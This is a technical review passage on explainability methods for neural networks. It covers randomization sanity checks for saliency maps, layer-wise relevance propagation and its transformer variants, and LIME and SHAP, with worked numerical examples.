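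They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. The first two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order in which the maps rank the pixels, one using signed attributions and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. Real maps scored close to zero on all four when compared with random noise, so a high score indicates a resemblance.

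| Method | Effect of randomizing the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly any change | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly any change | Failed |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs changed almost at once, but the outline of the object remained | Depends on whether signs are kept |

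The test with shuffled labels gave similar results. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly this time, but the map of a digit still assigned positive values to most of its strokes. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input again changed sign but kept the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could easily mistake these maps for legitimate ones.

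Another test used a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Guided backpropagation gave almost indistinguishable maps for the trained network and one with completely random weights. A doctor looking at either map would see crisp bone contours and might conclude that the network had used them.

An edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces similar contours without a network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with the saliency maps and found that it looked strikingly like the guided backpropagation map. They also showed how a network can produce edges without having learned anything. For example, a network could simply add up the outputs of the small classifier's vertical-edge filter. On an even patch, the filter outputs zero and no gradient reaches the pixels. Where black meets white, the gradient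 is −3 on the two nearest black columns and 3 on the two nearest white ones, so the gradient map traces the edge. Adebayo and colleagues suggested, but did not prove, that something similar happens in networks with many layers.

Passing the tests shows only that a map depends on the weights and labels. Adebayo and colleagues proposed the tests as a minimum requirement for new methods "rather than a verdict on existing methods", though many readers took them as a verdict.

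### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had already found a mathematical reason for guided backpropagation's failure a few months earlier. They analysed a network with one convolutional layer of random filters and random output weights. For a patch $y$ of the image, each filter $w_i$ with output weight $V_i$ sends back

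$$h(V_i)\, w_i\, \mathbf{1}(w_i \cdot y > 0)$$

For the plain gradient, $h$ leaves $V_i$ as it is. For guided backpropagation, $h$ replaces negative values with zero. Only filters that respond to the patch contribute, and these all resemble it a little. Their differences cancel out in the average, which points in exactly the direction of the patch:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w \cdot y > 0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

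where $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights. With the plain gradient, $V_i$ is negative as often as positive, so the contributions cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive ones, which add up to a copy of the patch. Over all patches, this approximately recovers the input image, whichever class the researcher asks about.

The argument holds only when there are enough filters to average over, and smaller patches require fewer. In the experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters gave a better copy of the image than a fully connected one with 70,000 neurons. The deconvolutional method of Zeiler and Fergus produced noise in the simplest random network, but it recovered the image when Nie and colleagues added max pooling.

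Training changes this somewhat. Filters that have learned to detect edges remove featureless patches, so a trained network's maps look cleaner than a plain copy of the image and seem to concentrate on the object. But the network removes nearly the same patches whichever class the map is for. Nie and colleagues checked this on 10,000 ImageNet images by computing maps for two randomly chosen classes per image. The two maps differed much more with plain gradients than with guided backpropagation or deconvolution. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

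### Disputes about the randomization test

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients in the workshop paper *A Note about* against the claim that its maps hardly change. They blamed two choices in the analysis, one of which was to count every pixel. About 80 per cent of the pixels in an MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline, integrated gradients assigns them zero for any network. Two maps that share so many zeros will have a high rank correlation whatever the values of their other pixels. Two random maps of positive numbers had a correlation above 0.8 even when they shared zeros in only half of the positions.

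The other choice was to drop the signs of the attributions. The correlation between the maps of the trained and the randomized network fell to zero when the signs were kept, but leveled off at about 0.4 when the signs and the black pixels were removed. Sundararajan and Taly also explained this remaining correlation. Integrated gradients multiplies by the input, so the map of a random network is roughly the image times random numbers. Two such maps both tend to have large absolute values where the image is bright, and their average correlation was 0.42. They also noted that the randomized network's attributions added up to almost zero, which isn't visible in a picture rescaled to full contrast.

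*Sanity Checks* took account of this by reporting correlations with and without signs. The two groups then agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what counts as the explanation. If it is the list of signed numbers, integrated gradients passes the tests. Adebayo and colleagues were concerned with the picture, in which people could still recognize a bird after several blocks of the network were randomized. Sundararajan and Taly conceded that careful visualization needed more work. They had examined only integrated gradients on MNIST, and wrote that they had not shown attribution methods to be trustworthy.

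Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of tasks in these tests. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may well do the same. The two maps would then match even if the method were perfectly sensitive to the model. ImageNet photographs, which mostly have one object in the middle, could cause the same problem. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder because it affects both the trained model and the images.

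They designed tasks in which the correct map is known and a random network should not produce it. In one task, they put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, one from a first group of five classes and one from a second. The label depended only on the photograph from the first group, so in a picture of an espresso and a baboon, only the espresso mattered. After training, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso, while a random network's maps covered both halves, so guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

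Their evidence consists mainly of example maps, but it does show that guided backpropagation sometimes depends on the model. It also fits the theory of Nie and colleagues, since a network that has learned to ignore baboons can filter them out in its convolutional layers. For an ordinary classifier of single objects, however, a guided map still looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything, so a user learns little from it.

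Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, turned to the scoring. Many researchers had started to rank methods by how much their maps change. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. For two patches of unrelated noise, the covariance is zero on average and the score is close to its minimum. A method that ignores the network and outputs fresh noise every time would therefore come out near the top of the ranking. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which may account for part of their good result.

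Binder and colleagues also argued that a good map should not change completely, because randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the patch stays irrelevant whatever the upper layers do. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. If every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in another group of the same size, and both groups are given random weights, the weaker group's total exceeds the stronger group's at most about 3 per cent of the time when the stronger total is positive. In one network with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, the logits before and after randomizing a layer were still clearly correlated.

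They then compared the methods with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies, one after another, and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the reverse of its result in the randomization test. Several versions of relevance propagation also did well. (Some of the researchers had developed that method.)

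Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion has its own problem, because a partly blurred image is unlike the ones the network was trained on. The contradiction may also have another cause. In a photograph with one main object, blurring the most detailed regions will usually destroy the object, and a method that redraws detailed regions can find them without using any information about the class. Both test results would then be correct, because guided backpropagation can locate parts of the image that matter to the prediction without showing what the network has learned about them. Binder and colleagues recommended the randomization test as a pass-or-fail check but advised against using it to rank the methods that pass.

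### Changing the map without changing the prediction

The randomization tests check whether a map changes when the network does. Four other studies looked for maps that change when the network's behaviour stays the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, added a constant to every input and adjusted the network so that all its predictions stayed the same. For example, with one input, the function $2x + 1$ at $x = 3$ and the function $2x - 1$ at $x = 4$ both give 7, and both have a gradient of 2. But gradient times input gives 6 for the first and 8 for the second, as does integrated gradients with a baseline of 0. If the second baseline moves to 1 along with the input, integrated gradients gives 6 in both cases, so its result depends on whether the baseline still represents the same thing after the shift.

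Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and found image changes, too small for people to notice, that moved the highlighted areas without changing the predicted label. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, made the map resemble an unrelated picture of their choice while leaving the network's output almost unchanged. They attributed this to the strong curvature of the network's function, and found that smoothing the function made the maps more stable. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, altered the network instead of the images. Its accuracy fell only slightly, but its maps, including those from Grad-CAM, became misleading across a whole set of test images.

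The maps in these studies were not necessarily wrong. In the studies that altered the image, a gradient map may have correctly shown a gradient that had itself changed. A gradient describes only what tiny changes to one image would do, and a nearby image can have a very different gradient. In the study that altered the network, the new network may also have reached its predictions differently. The results are a more serious problem for auditing, because an auditor who receives the image or the network from someone with an interest in the outcome cannot rely on the map, even if the predictions look normal.

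### Whether maps help people find a faulty model

Selvaraju and colleagues reported that Guided Grad-CAM helped untrained participants recognize the better of two networks, even when both made the same predictions. Yet Guided Grad-CAM is one of the two methods that failed the randomization test. These results fit Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that an explanation can help people without being faithful to the model.

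*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, examined how well attribution methods detect several kinds of fault. The methods could reveal that a model relied on the background of its images, but did not reliably identify mislabelled training examples. Methods that modify the backward pass, such as guided backpropagation, could not distinguish a trained network from one with random upper layers. In a user study, participants failed to identify defective models from the attributions and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

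In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on artificial cues and tested whether explanations would reveal a cue that the user did not know about. Attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective, especially when the cue had no visible location, such as a blurred background. The maps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a cue when it didn't. These results undermine the use of saliency maps to search for unknown faults, although a developer who already suspects that a model relies on a hospital's mark on an X-ray may still learn something by checking whether the map highlights it.

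### Which claims failed

The strongest evidence is against judging a saliency map by its appearance. Guided backpropagation produced some of the most convincing maps, but on ordinary classifiers it also produced them for networks with random weights. Plain gradients, Grad-CAM and the signed values of integrated gradients do respond to the weights and labels, and the broader claim that saliency maps ignore the model was never established.

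It is also unclear how faithful the methods that passed are. Gradients describe only the effect of tiny changes to the input, and noise can also pass the randomization test. Integrated gradients accounts for the full difference in output between an input and a baseline, but the result depends on the chosen baseline and path. A researcher can use the map to pick a region, then test whether it matters by hiding it in several ways and checking how the prediction changes.

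## Layer-wise relevance propagation

A gradient map shows how a score would change if the pixels changed slightly. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to divide up the score itself, so that each pixel receives a share and the shares add up to the output. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), treats the output score as the relevance of the output neuron and works backwards. Each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons that feed it, and each of those adds up what it receives. If nothing is lost on the way, the total is the same in every layer:

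$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p$$

where $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ and $R_p$ that of pixel $p$. This property, conservation, resembles the completeness of integrated gradients but applies to every layer.

Bach and colleagues pointed out that conservation alone does not make an explanation meaningful. For example, one could divide a linear model's output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The shares would add up to the output, but an input that lowered the score would appear to have raised it. LRP is therefore a family of rules for sharing relevance, and its results depend heavily on the choice of rule.

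### The rules on one neuron

The basic rule shares relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and its connection to neuron $j$ has weight $w_{ij}$, the contribution is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_k z_{kj}$$

For a neuron with inputs 1 and 2, weights 3 and −1, and no bias, the contributions are 3 and −2. The output is therefore 1, and the inputs receive relevances of 3 and −2. Both relevances are larger in magnitude than the output because the contributions partly cancel.

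When they cancel almost completely, the shares can become enormous. If the second weight were −1.45, the contributions would be 3 and −2.9 and their sum only 0.1. A relevance of 1 arriving from the layer above would then turn into 30 and −29. The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the relevances in the original example become 3/1.25 = 2.4 and −2/1.25 = −1.6. They add up to 0.8, so a fifth of the relevance is lost. In the example with near-complete cancellation, they become about 8.6 and −8.3, and more than 70 per cent is lost. The epsilon rule suppresses the neurons whose inputs conflict most. This can make a map less noisy, but the map no longer accounts for the whole score. A neuron's added constant also absorbs some relevance, even under the basic rule.

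Bach and colleagues also proposed a rule that shares relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions. With the sign convention of later papers,

$$R_i = \alpha P_i - \beta N_i, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

where $P_i$ is the relevance that neuron $i$ would receive under the basic rule if only positive contributions counted, and $N_i$ is what it would receive if only negative ones did. The gamma rule, which the Berlin group added in 2019, keeps a single sum but strengthens the positive weights $w_{ij}^+$:

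$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k a_k\,(w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+)}\, R_j$$

On the example neuron, the rules give these results:

| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.25 | 2.4 | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

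Four of the five rules conserve relevance, but their results differ on whether the second input counted against the output a lot, a little or not at all.

### Deep Taylor decomposition and the link to gradients

In 2017, Grégoire Montavon and colleagues in Berlin offered a justification for some of these rules, called deep Taylor decomposition. The 2015 paper had already described a one-step version. It looks for an image $x_0$ close to $x$ for which the classifier is undecided, so that $f(x_0) = 0$, and approximates the score by

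$$f(x) \approx \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}(x_0)\,(x_p - x_{0,p})$$

Each first-order term in a Taylor expansion of the network's output is one pixel's share of that output. Deep Taylor decomposition applies this expansion to one neuron at a time, which makes it much easier to find a root (a point where the output is zero).

The example neuron computes $3x_1 - x_2$, which has many roots. The root (0, 0) gives shares of 3 and −2, as in the basic rule. Lowering only the first input leads to the root (2/3, 2), with shares of 1 and 0, as in the alpha-beta rule with β = 0. The nearest root is (0.7, 2.1), with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, so the second input gets credit for the output even though it lowered it. Deep Taylor decomposition uses the second root if the inputs cannot be negative, as after rectification, and the third if they can take any value. The theory therefore replaces choosing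 a rule with choosing a root, which also needs to be justified.

Marco Ancona and colleagues found in 2017 that the epsilon rule with a negligible $\varepsilon$ is a modified form of gradient times input. The ordinary gradient multiplies by the slope $g'(z)$ of each activation function, while this rule multiplies by the ratio $g(z)/z$. For a rectifier, both are 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. In a network made only of linear layers, rectifiers and max pooling, the rule is therefore exactly gradient times input and has the same problem with saturation. This means that in ordinary image classifiers, LRP differs from gradient times input mainly when researchers use other LRP rules. The two methods differ for other activation functions. For the hyperbolic tangent at $z = 2$, the ratio is 0.48 and the slope only 0.07.

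### The horse classifier

LRP's best-known result concerns a classifier that recognized horses for the wrong reason. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the classifier to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) compared two models on Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics of small image patches and feeds them to a linear model. The neural network had a much higher mean average precision overall (a measure of how well a model ranks the right photographs first), at 72.1 per cent against 60.0. On horses, however, the scores were almost equal, at 81.6 and 80.5 per cent.

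In the heat maps, the neural network's relevance was on the horse, while most of the Fisher vector model's was in the bottom left corner, where some photographs had a copyright tag. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) reported that about a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When they removed the tag from a photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognized the horse, but the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse.

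These edits are much stronger evidence than the heat maps, although the researchers used the maps to decide what to edit. Nobody had noticed the tag before, so LRP helped find an unknown fault. Participants in later user studies often failed to do this with attribution maps. But the tag was an easy case because it was a small visible object that usually appeared in the same part of the image.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) so that people wouldn't have to look through thousands of heat maps. It computes a map for every image in a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones. A person then inspects the clearly distinct groups. For the Fisher vector model's horses, SpRAy produced four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright photographs, tags in wide photographs, and hurdles or other riding equipment. It also revealed a fault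 in the neural network, which partly recognized aeroplanes by the padding added to make the photographs square. People had inspected heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

The study's longer preprint, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), also examined networks that played the video game Breakout. Over six training runs, relevance concentrated first on the ball, then on the paddle, and finally on the tunnel that good players dig through the wall of bricks. Gradient maps of the same networks never highlighted the tunnel. A later review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, lists similar shortcuts in other fields, such as medicine, where some models rely on hospital identifiers.

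### Maps that do not depend on the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) showed in *When Explanations Lie* that several of the rules can give almost the same explanation for different classes. With β = 0, every share a neuron passes down is zero or positive. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first passes 80 per cent of its relevance to the first neuron below and 20 per cent to the second, while the second splits its relevance 40 to 60 between them. The explanation for "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first neuron, and the explanation for "dog" with all of it on the second. One layer down, the first neuron has 80 per cent of the relevance for cat and 40 per cent for dog. After five layers, it has 67 per cent for cat and 66 per cent for dog.

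Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the product of many matrices without negative entries approaches a matrix of rank one. Such a matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the last layers, which decide between the classes, can change only the overall strength or sign of the map.

They tested the methods on 200 images per network, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 (another ImageNet classifier) and a small network with six layers. In one test, they started the backward pass from two random relevance vectors and measured how far the results pointed in the same direction. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, reached at least 0.99 for most of the modified rules, including the common setting α = 2, β = 1. Maps for the correct class and a random class were also almost identical. The basic rule did not have this problem, nor did DeepLIFT,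 a related method that compares activations with those on a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT failed too. (They also found a bug in the code that Adebayo and colleagues had used for guided backpropagation, which made its maps look too constant when early layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation still failed after the correction.)

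The Berlin group's first answer was to combine rules, using the basic or epsilon rule in the final layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues tested this too. In VGG-16, randomizing the weights did change the maps, but mainly by making whole regions stronger or weaker, and in ResNet-50 the problem remained. In the group's second answer, Binder and colleagues criticized the randomization test and its scoring, but their criticism doesn't explain why the maps for two different classes were almost identical.

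This criticism does not undermine the horse result, because the Fisher vector model has few layers and the researchers used the basic and epsilon rules on it, splitting relevance evenly over the pixels of each patch. They used α = 2, β = 1 for the neural network, but they confirmed the padding fault by changing the padding. The Breakout maps are weaker evidence because they were made with α = 1, β = 0, and the researchers did not confirm them by an intervention. The problem may not matter for some purposes, and Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans in which local signs are enough to identify Alzheimer's disease. But a map made with these α and β settings usually cannot show why a deep classifier chose one class over another.

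*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such maps represent the input information used in a decision rather than a score for each input. This would explain why they can look informative yet change little when the model's weights change.

### Attention and layer normalization

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) was an early application of LRP to transformers, measuring the relevance of attention heads in a translation model. But *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) analysed gradient times input as an LRP rule and showed that two operations in transformers break conservation of relevance.

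One is layer normalization, which subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation. Activations of 3 and 1 become 1 and −1, and so do activations of 6 and 2. Since scaling all the inputs together has no effect on the output, the products of input and gradient add up to almost zero. Precisely,

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

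where $x$ and $y$ are the activations before and after normalization, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, only about a hundred-thousandth of the relevance gets through.

The other operation is attention. A head's output is $y_j = \sum_i x_i p_{ij}$, where $p_{ij}$ is the attention weight. Each token affects this output through both its content $x_i$ and its influence on the weights. Gradient times input counts both effects, and the resulting relevance scores generally don't add up to the relevance of the output.

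Ali and colleagues solved both problems by treating the attention weights and the normalization factor as constants during the backward pass. The head then becomes a linear layer, and the basic rule applies:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\, p_{i'j}}\, R(y_j)$$

If an attention head gives a weight of 0.75 to a token with the value 4 and 0.25 to one with the value −8, its output is 1 and the tokens receive relevances of 3 and −2. To implement this, a programmer only has to stop the gradient at the attention weights and the normalization factor, then compute gradient times input as usual. However, the explanation covers only what a head moved, not why it attended to those tokens.

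They tested the method on nine datasets of text, images and molecules. In one test, they started from an empty input, added features from most to least relevant, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. The method had the best score on all nine datasets. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, it scored 0.908, compared with 0.847 for ordinary gradient times input and 0.664 for a random order. Almost all of the gain came from the rule for layer normalization, which scored 0.907 on its own, compared with 0.855 for the attention rule alone. The combined method was also best on all nine datasets when they removed the least relevant features first and measured how little the output changed. Both tests use incomplete inputs, which are rare in the models' training data.

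AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, assigns relevance to the attention weights. It divides a head's relevance equally between the weights and the content they multiply, then uses a Taylor expansion to pass the weights' share back through the softmax to the tokens that determined those weights. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes a version that needs only one backward pass with a modified gradient. Relevance patching (RelP), developed after AttnLRP, uses similar gradients to score a model's internal components.

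### Evaluations since 2025

Later comparisons disagree about whether relevance should pass through the softmax. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compared relevance scores with the effect of removing one word at a time. The two agreed better when relevance bypassed the softmax, as in the simpler rule of Ali and colleagues, than under AttnLRP. The study also found that AttnLRP can give different results when the same computation is written in different ways. However, removing single words is an imperfect standard. If either of two words is enough for a prediction, removing one changes little, even though the model uses both.

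*HiLRP* (2026) measured how much relevance is conserved in vision transformers. AttnLRP's softmax rule kept only 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 when the attention weights were treated as constants. On one standard model, however, AttnLRP's rule located the object better. The paper still treats the weights as constants by default so that the map accounts for the score, despite the worse localization.

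The choice of LRP rule seems to matter less in biology. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested attribution methods on models trained on the gene activity of individual cells. LRP was the most faithful method for every architecture when the researchers altered the inputs in order of their attribution scores. AttnLRP did better than the simpler rule on two of the three reported measures and worse on the third. In a model that predicts how cells respond to an intervention, the two rules ranked the genes within a cell in almost the same order (correlation 0.999).

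Other work has tried to make the method more complete or easier to apply. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP should also assign relevance to token positions, which earlier rules left out. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for the basic operations in a network's computation graph instead of for whole layers, so researchers don't need to write new rules for every architecture.

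## LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP need only a model's outputs on inputs the researcher chooses, whereas relevance propagation needs access to a network's weights and activations. LIME and SHAP therefore also work on models other than neural networks, such as random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It approximates a complicated model near one input with a simple model that people can read. For a text classifier, it works as follows:

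1. Describe the text by which words are present.
2. Perturb it by deleting a random number of randomly chosen words, and repeat this to get thousands of altered copies.
3. Query the model for its output on every copy.
4. Weight each copy $z$ by its closeness to the original text $x$, using $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls.
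5. Fit a linear model that uses at most $K$ words. A procedure called the lasso picks the words, and weighted least squares then sets their coefficients.

The fit makes the weighted error as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $g$ is the linear one, and $z'$ lists which words are present in copy $z$. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar neighbouring pixels instead of deleting words.

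The width $\sigma$ can change the explanation greatly. A classifier might give the review "not bad" a 0.8 probability of being positive, "bad" 0.1, "not" 0.3 and an empty text 0.5. If all four versions count equally, the best linear fit has a coefficient of 0.25 for "not" and 0.05 for "bad". If $\sigma$ is so small that the empty text hardly counts, the coefficients are about 0.7 and 0.5.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two other limits. A linear model may fit badly even close to the input, although LIME can measure this on its own samples. The chosen features may also be unable to represent the reason for a prediction. For example, if a classifier labels sepia photographs as "retro", greying out patches won't reveal that it relies on the overall tint.

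"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested the faithfulness of its explanations on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words per review, so the words that mattered were known. LIME found more than 90 per cent of these words on average. The paper also examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME's explanations showed that the classifier relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, almost all of them from the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3 per cent. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning then used LIME's explanations to choose words to delete. After three rounds of under four minutes each, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web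 pages, which the workers had never seen.

### The husky and the wolf

In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

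The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier before and after seeing LIME's explanations for the same photographs.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
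| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. Snow is also an easy cue to recognize once LIME highlights it. Adebayo and colleagues later found that the explanations they tested were ineffective at revealing unsuspected cues.

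### SHAP and the Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and four other methods all explain a prediction as a sum with one term per feature. They then looked for the sum with the best properties and found it in game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley had proposed a way to divide a group's profit among its members according to what each one adds. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) treats the features as the members and the model's output as the profit:

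$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of all features, $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present, and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose a credit model outputs 20 with no features, 50 with income alone, 30 with debt alone and 80 with both. Adding income first raises the output by 30 (from 20 to 50), and adding it after debt raises the output by 50 (from 30 to 80). Income's Shapley value is the average of the two, 40. Debt adds 10 if it comes first and 30 if it comes after income, so its Shapley value is 20. The two values sum to 60, the full rise from 20 to 80.

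Lundberg and Lee required attributions to satisfy three axioms. Local accuracy is the same property as the completeness of integrated gradients. Missingness means that an absent feature gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall. If the output with both features rose from 80 to 90, for example, income's attribution would rise from 40 to 45 and debt's from 20 to 25. Using a 1985 theorem by H. Peyton Young, Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy all three axioms.

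"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" also compared SHAP values with human judgement. In one story, three men earned money together according to the highest of their scores, which were 5, 4 and 0. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0, because the second man would have earned 4 without the first. The 52 participants gave answers closer to SHAP than to LIME or DeepLIFT, and so did 30 participants given a second story about disease symptoms. This shows that people find the division natural, but not that it is faithful to a complicated model.

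### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

An exact calculation has to consider every subset of the features. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, and each additional feature doubles the number. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, estimates the values from a sample of subsets with a weighted linear regression, much as LIME does. Instead of LIME's closeness, it weights a subset of $s$ out of $M$ features by

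$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

With four features, KernelSHAP gives each subset of one or three features a weight of 0.25 and each subset of two a weight of 0.125. It gives the empty and full sets infinite weight, which forces the regression to match the model's output on both. LIME would give a subset with one feature little weight because it is far from the original input. With KernelSHAP's weights, the regression on all subsets gives exactly the Shapley values.

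TreeSHAP is a faster method for decision trees and tree ensembles. At each branch, it tracks the proportion of all feature subsets that would go down each side. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) explains that it must do this separately for every subset size, because the Shapley formula weights sizes differently. According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), the running time grows with $TLD^2$ instead of $TLM2^M$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the number of leaves, $D$ the depth and $M$ the number of features. For trees of depth 6 with 20 features, $D^2$ is 36 and $M2^M$ is about 21 million.

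### What it means for a feature to be absent

The formula requires the model's output when some features are absent, but most models can't run without a value for every feature. The simplest solution is to take the missing values from a baseline. In the credit example, the output of 20 with no features would come from some baseline applicant. If that baseline applicant had the real applicant's income but the same debt as before, the output with no features would be 50, income alone would also give 50, and debt alone would give 80. Income would then get 0 and debt would get 30, although neither the model nor the real applicant had changed.

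*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attribution can depend even on how a variable is coded. In its linear model example with a baseline of all zeros, being male gets an attribution of 0 if the data record men as 0 and −10 if they record men as 1, although the two versions of the model make identical predictions. Averaging over many baselines from the data removes this problem but leaves open how to handle correlated features.

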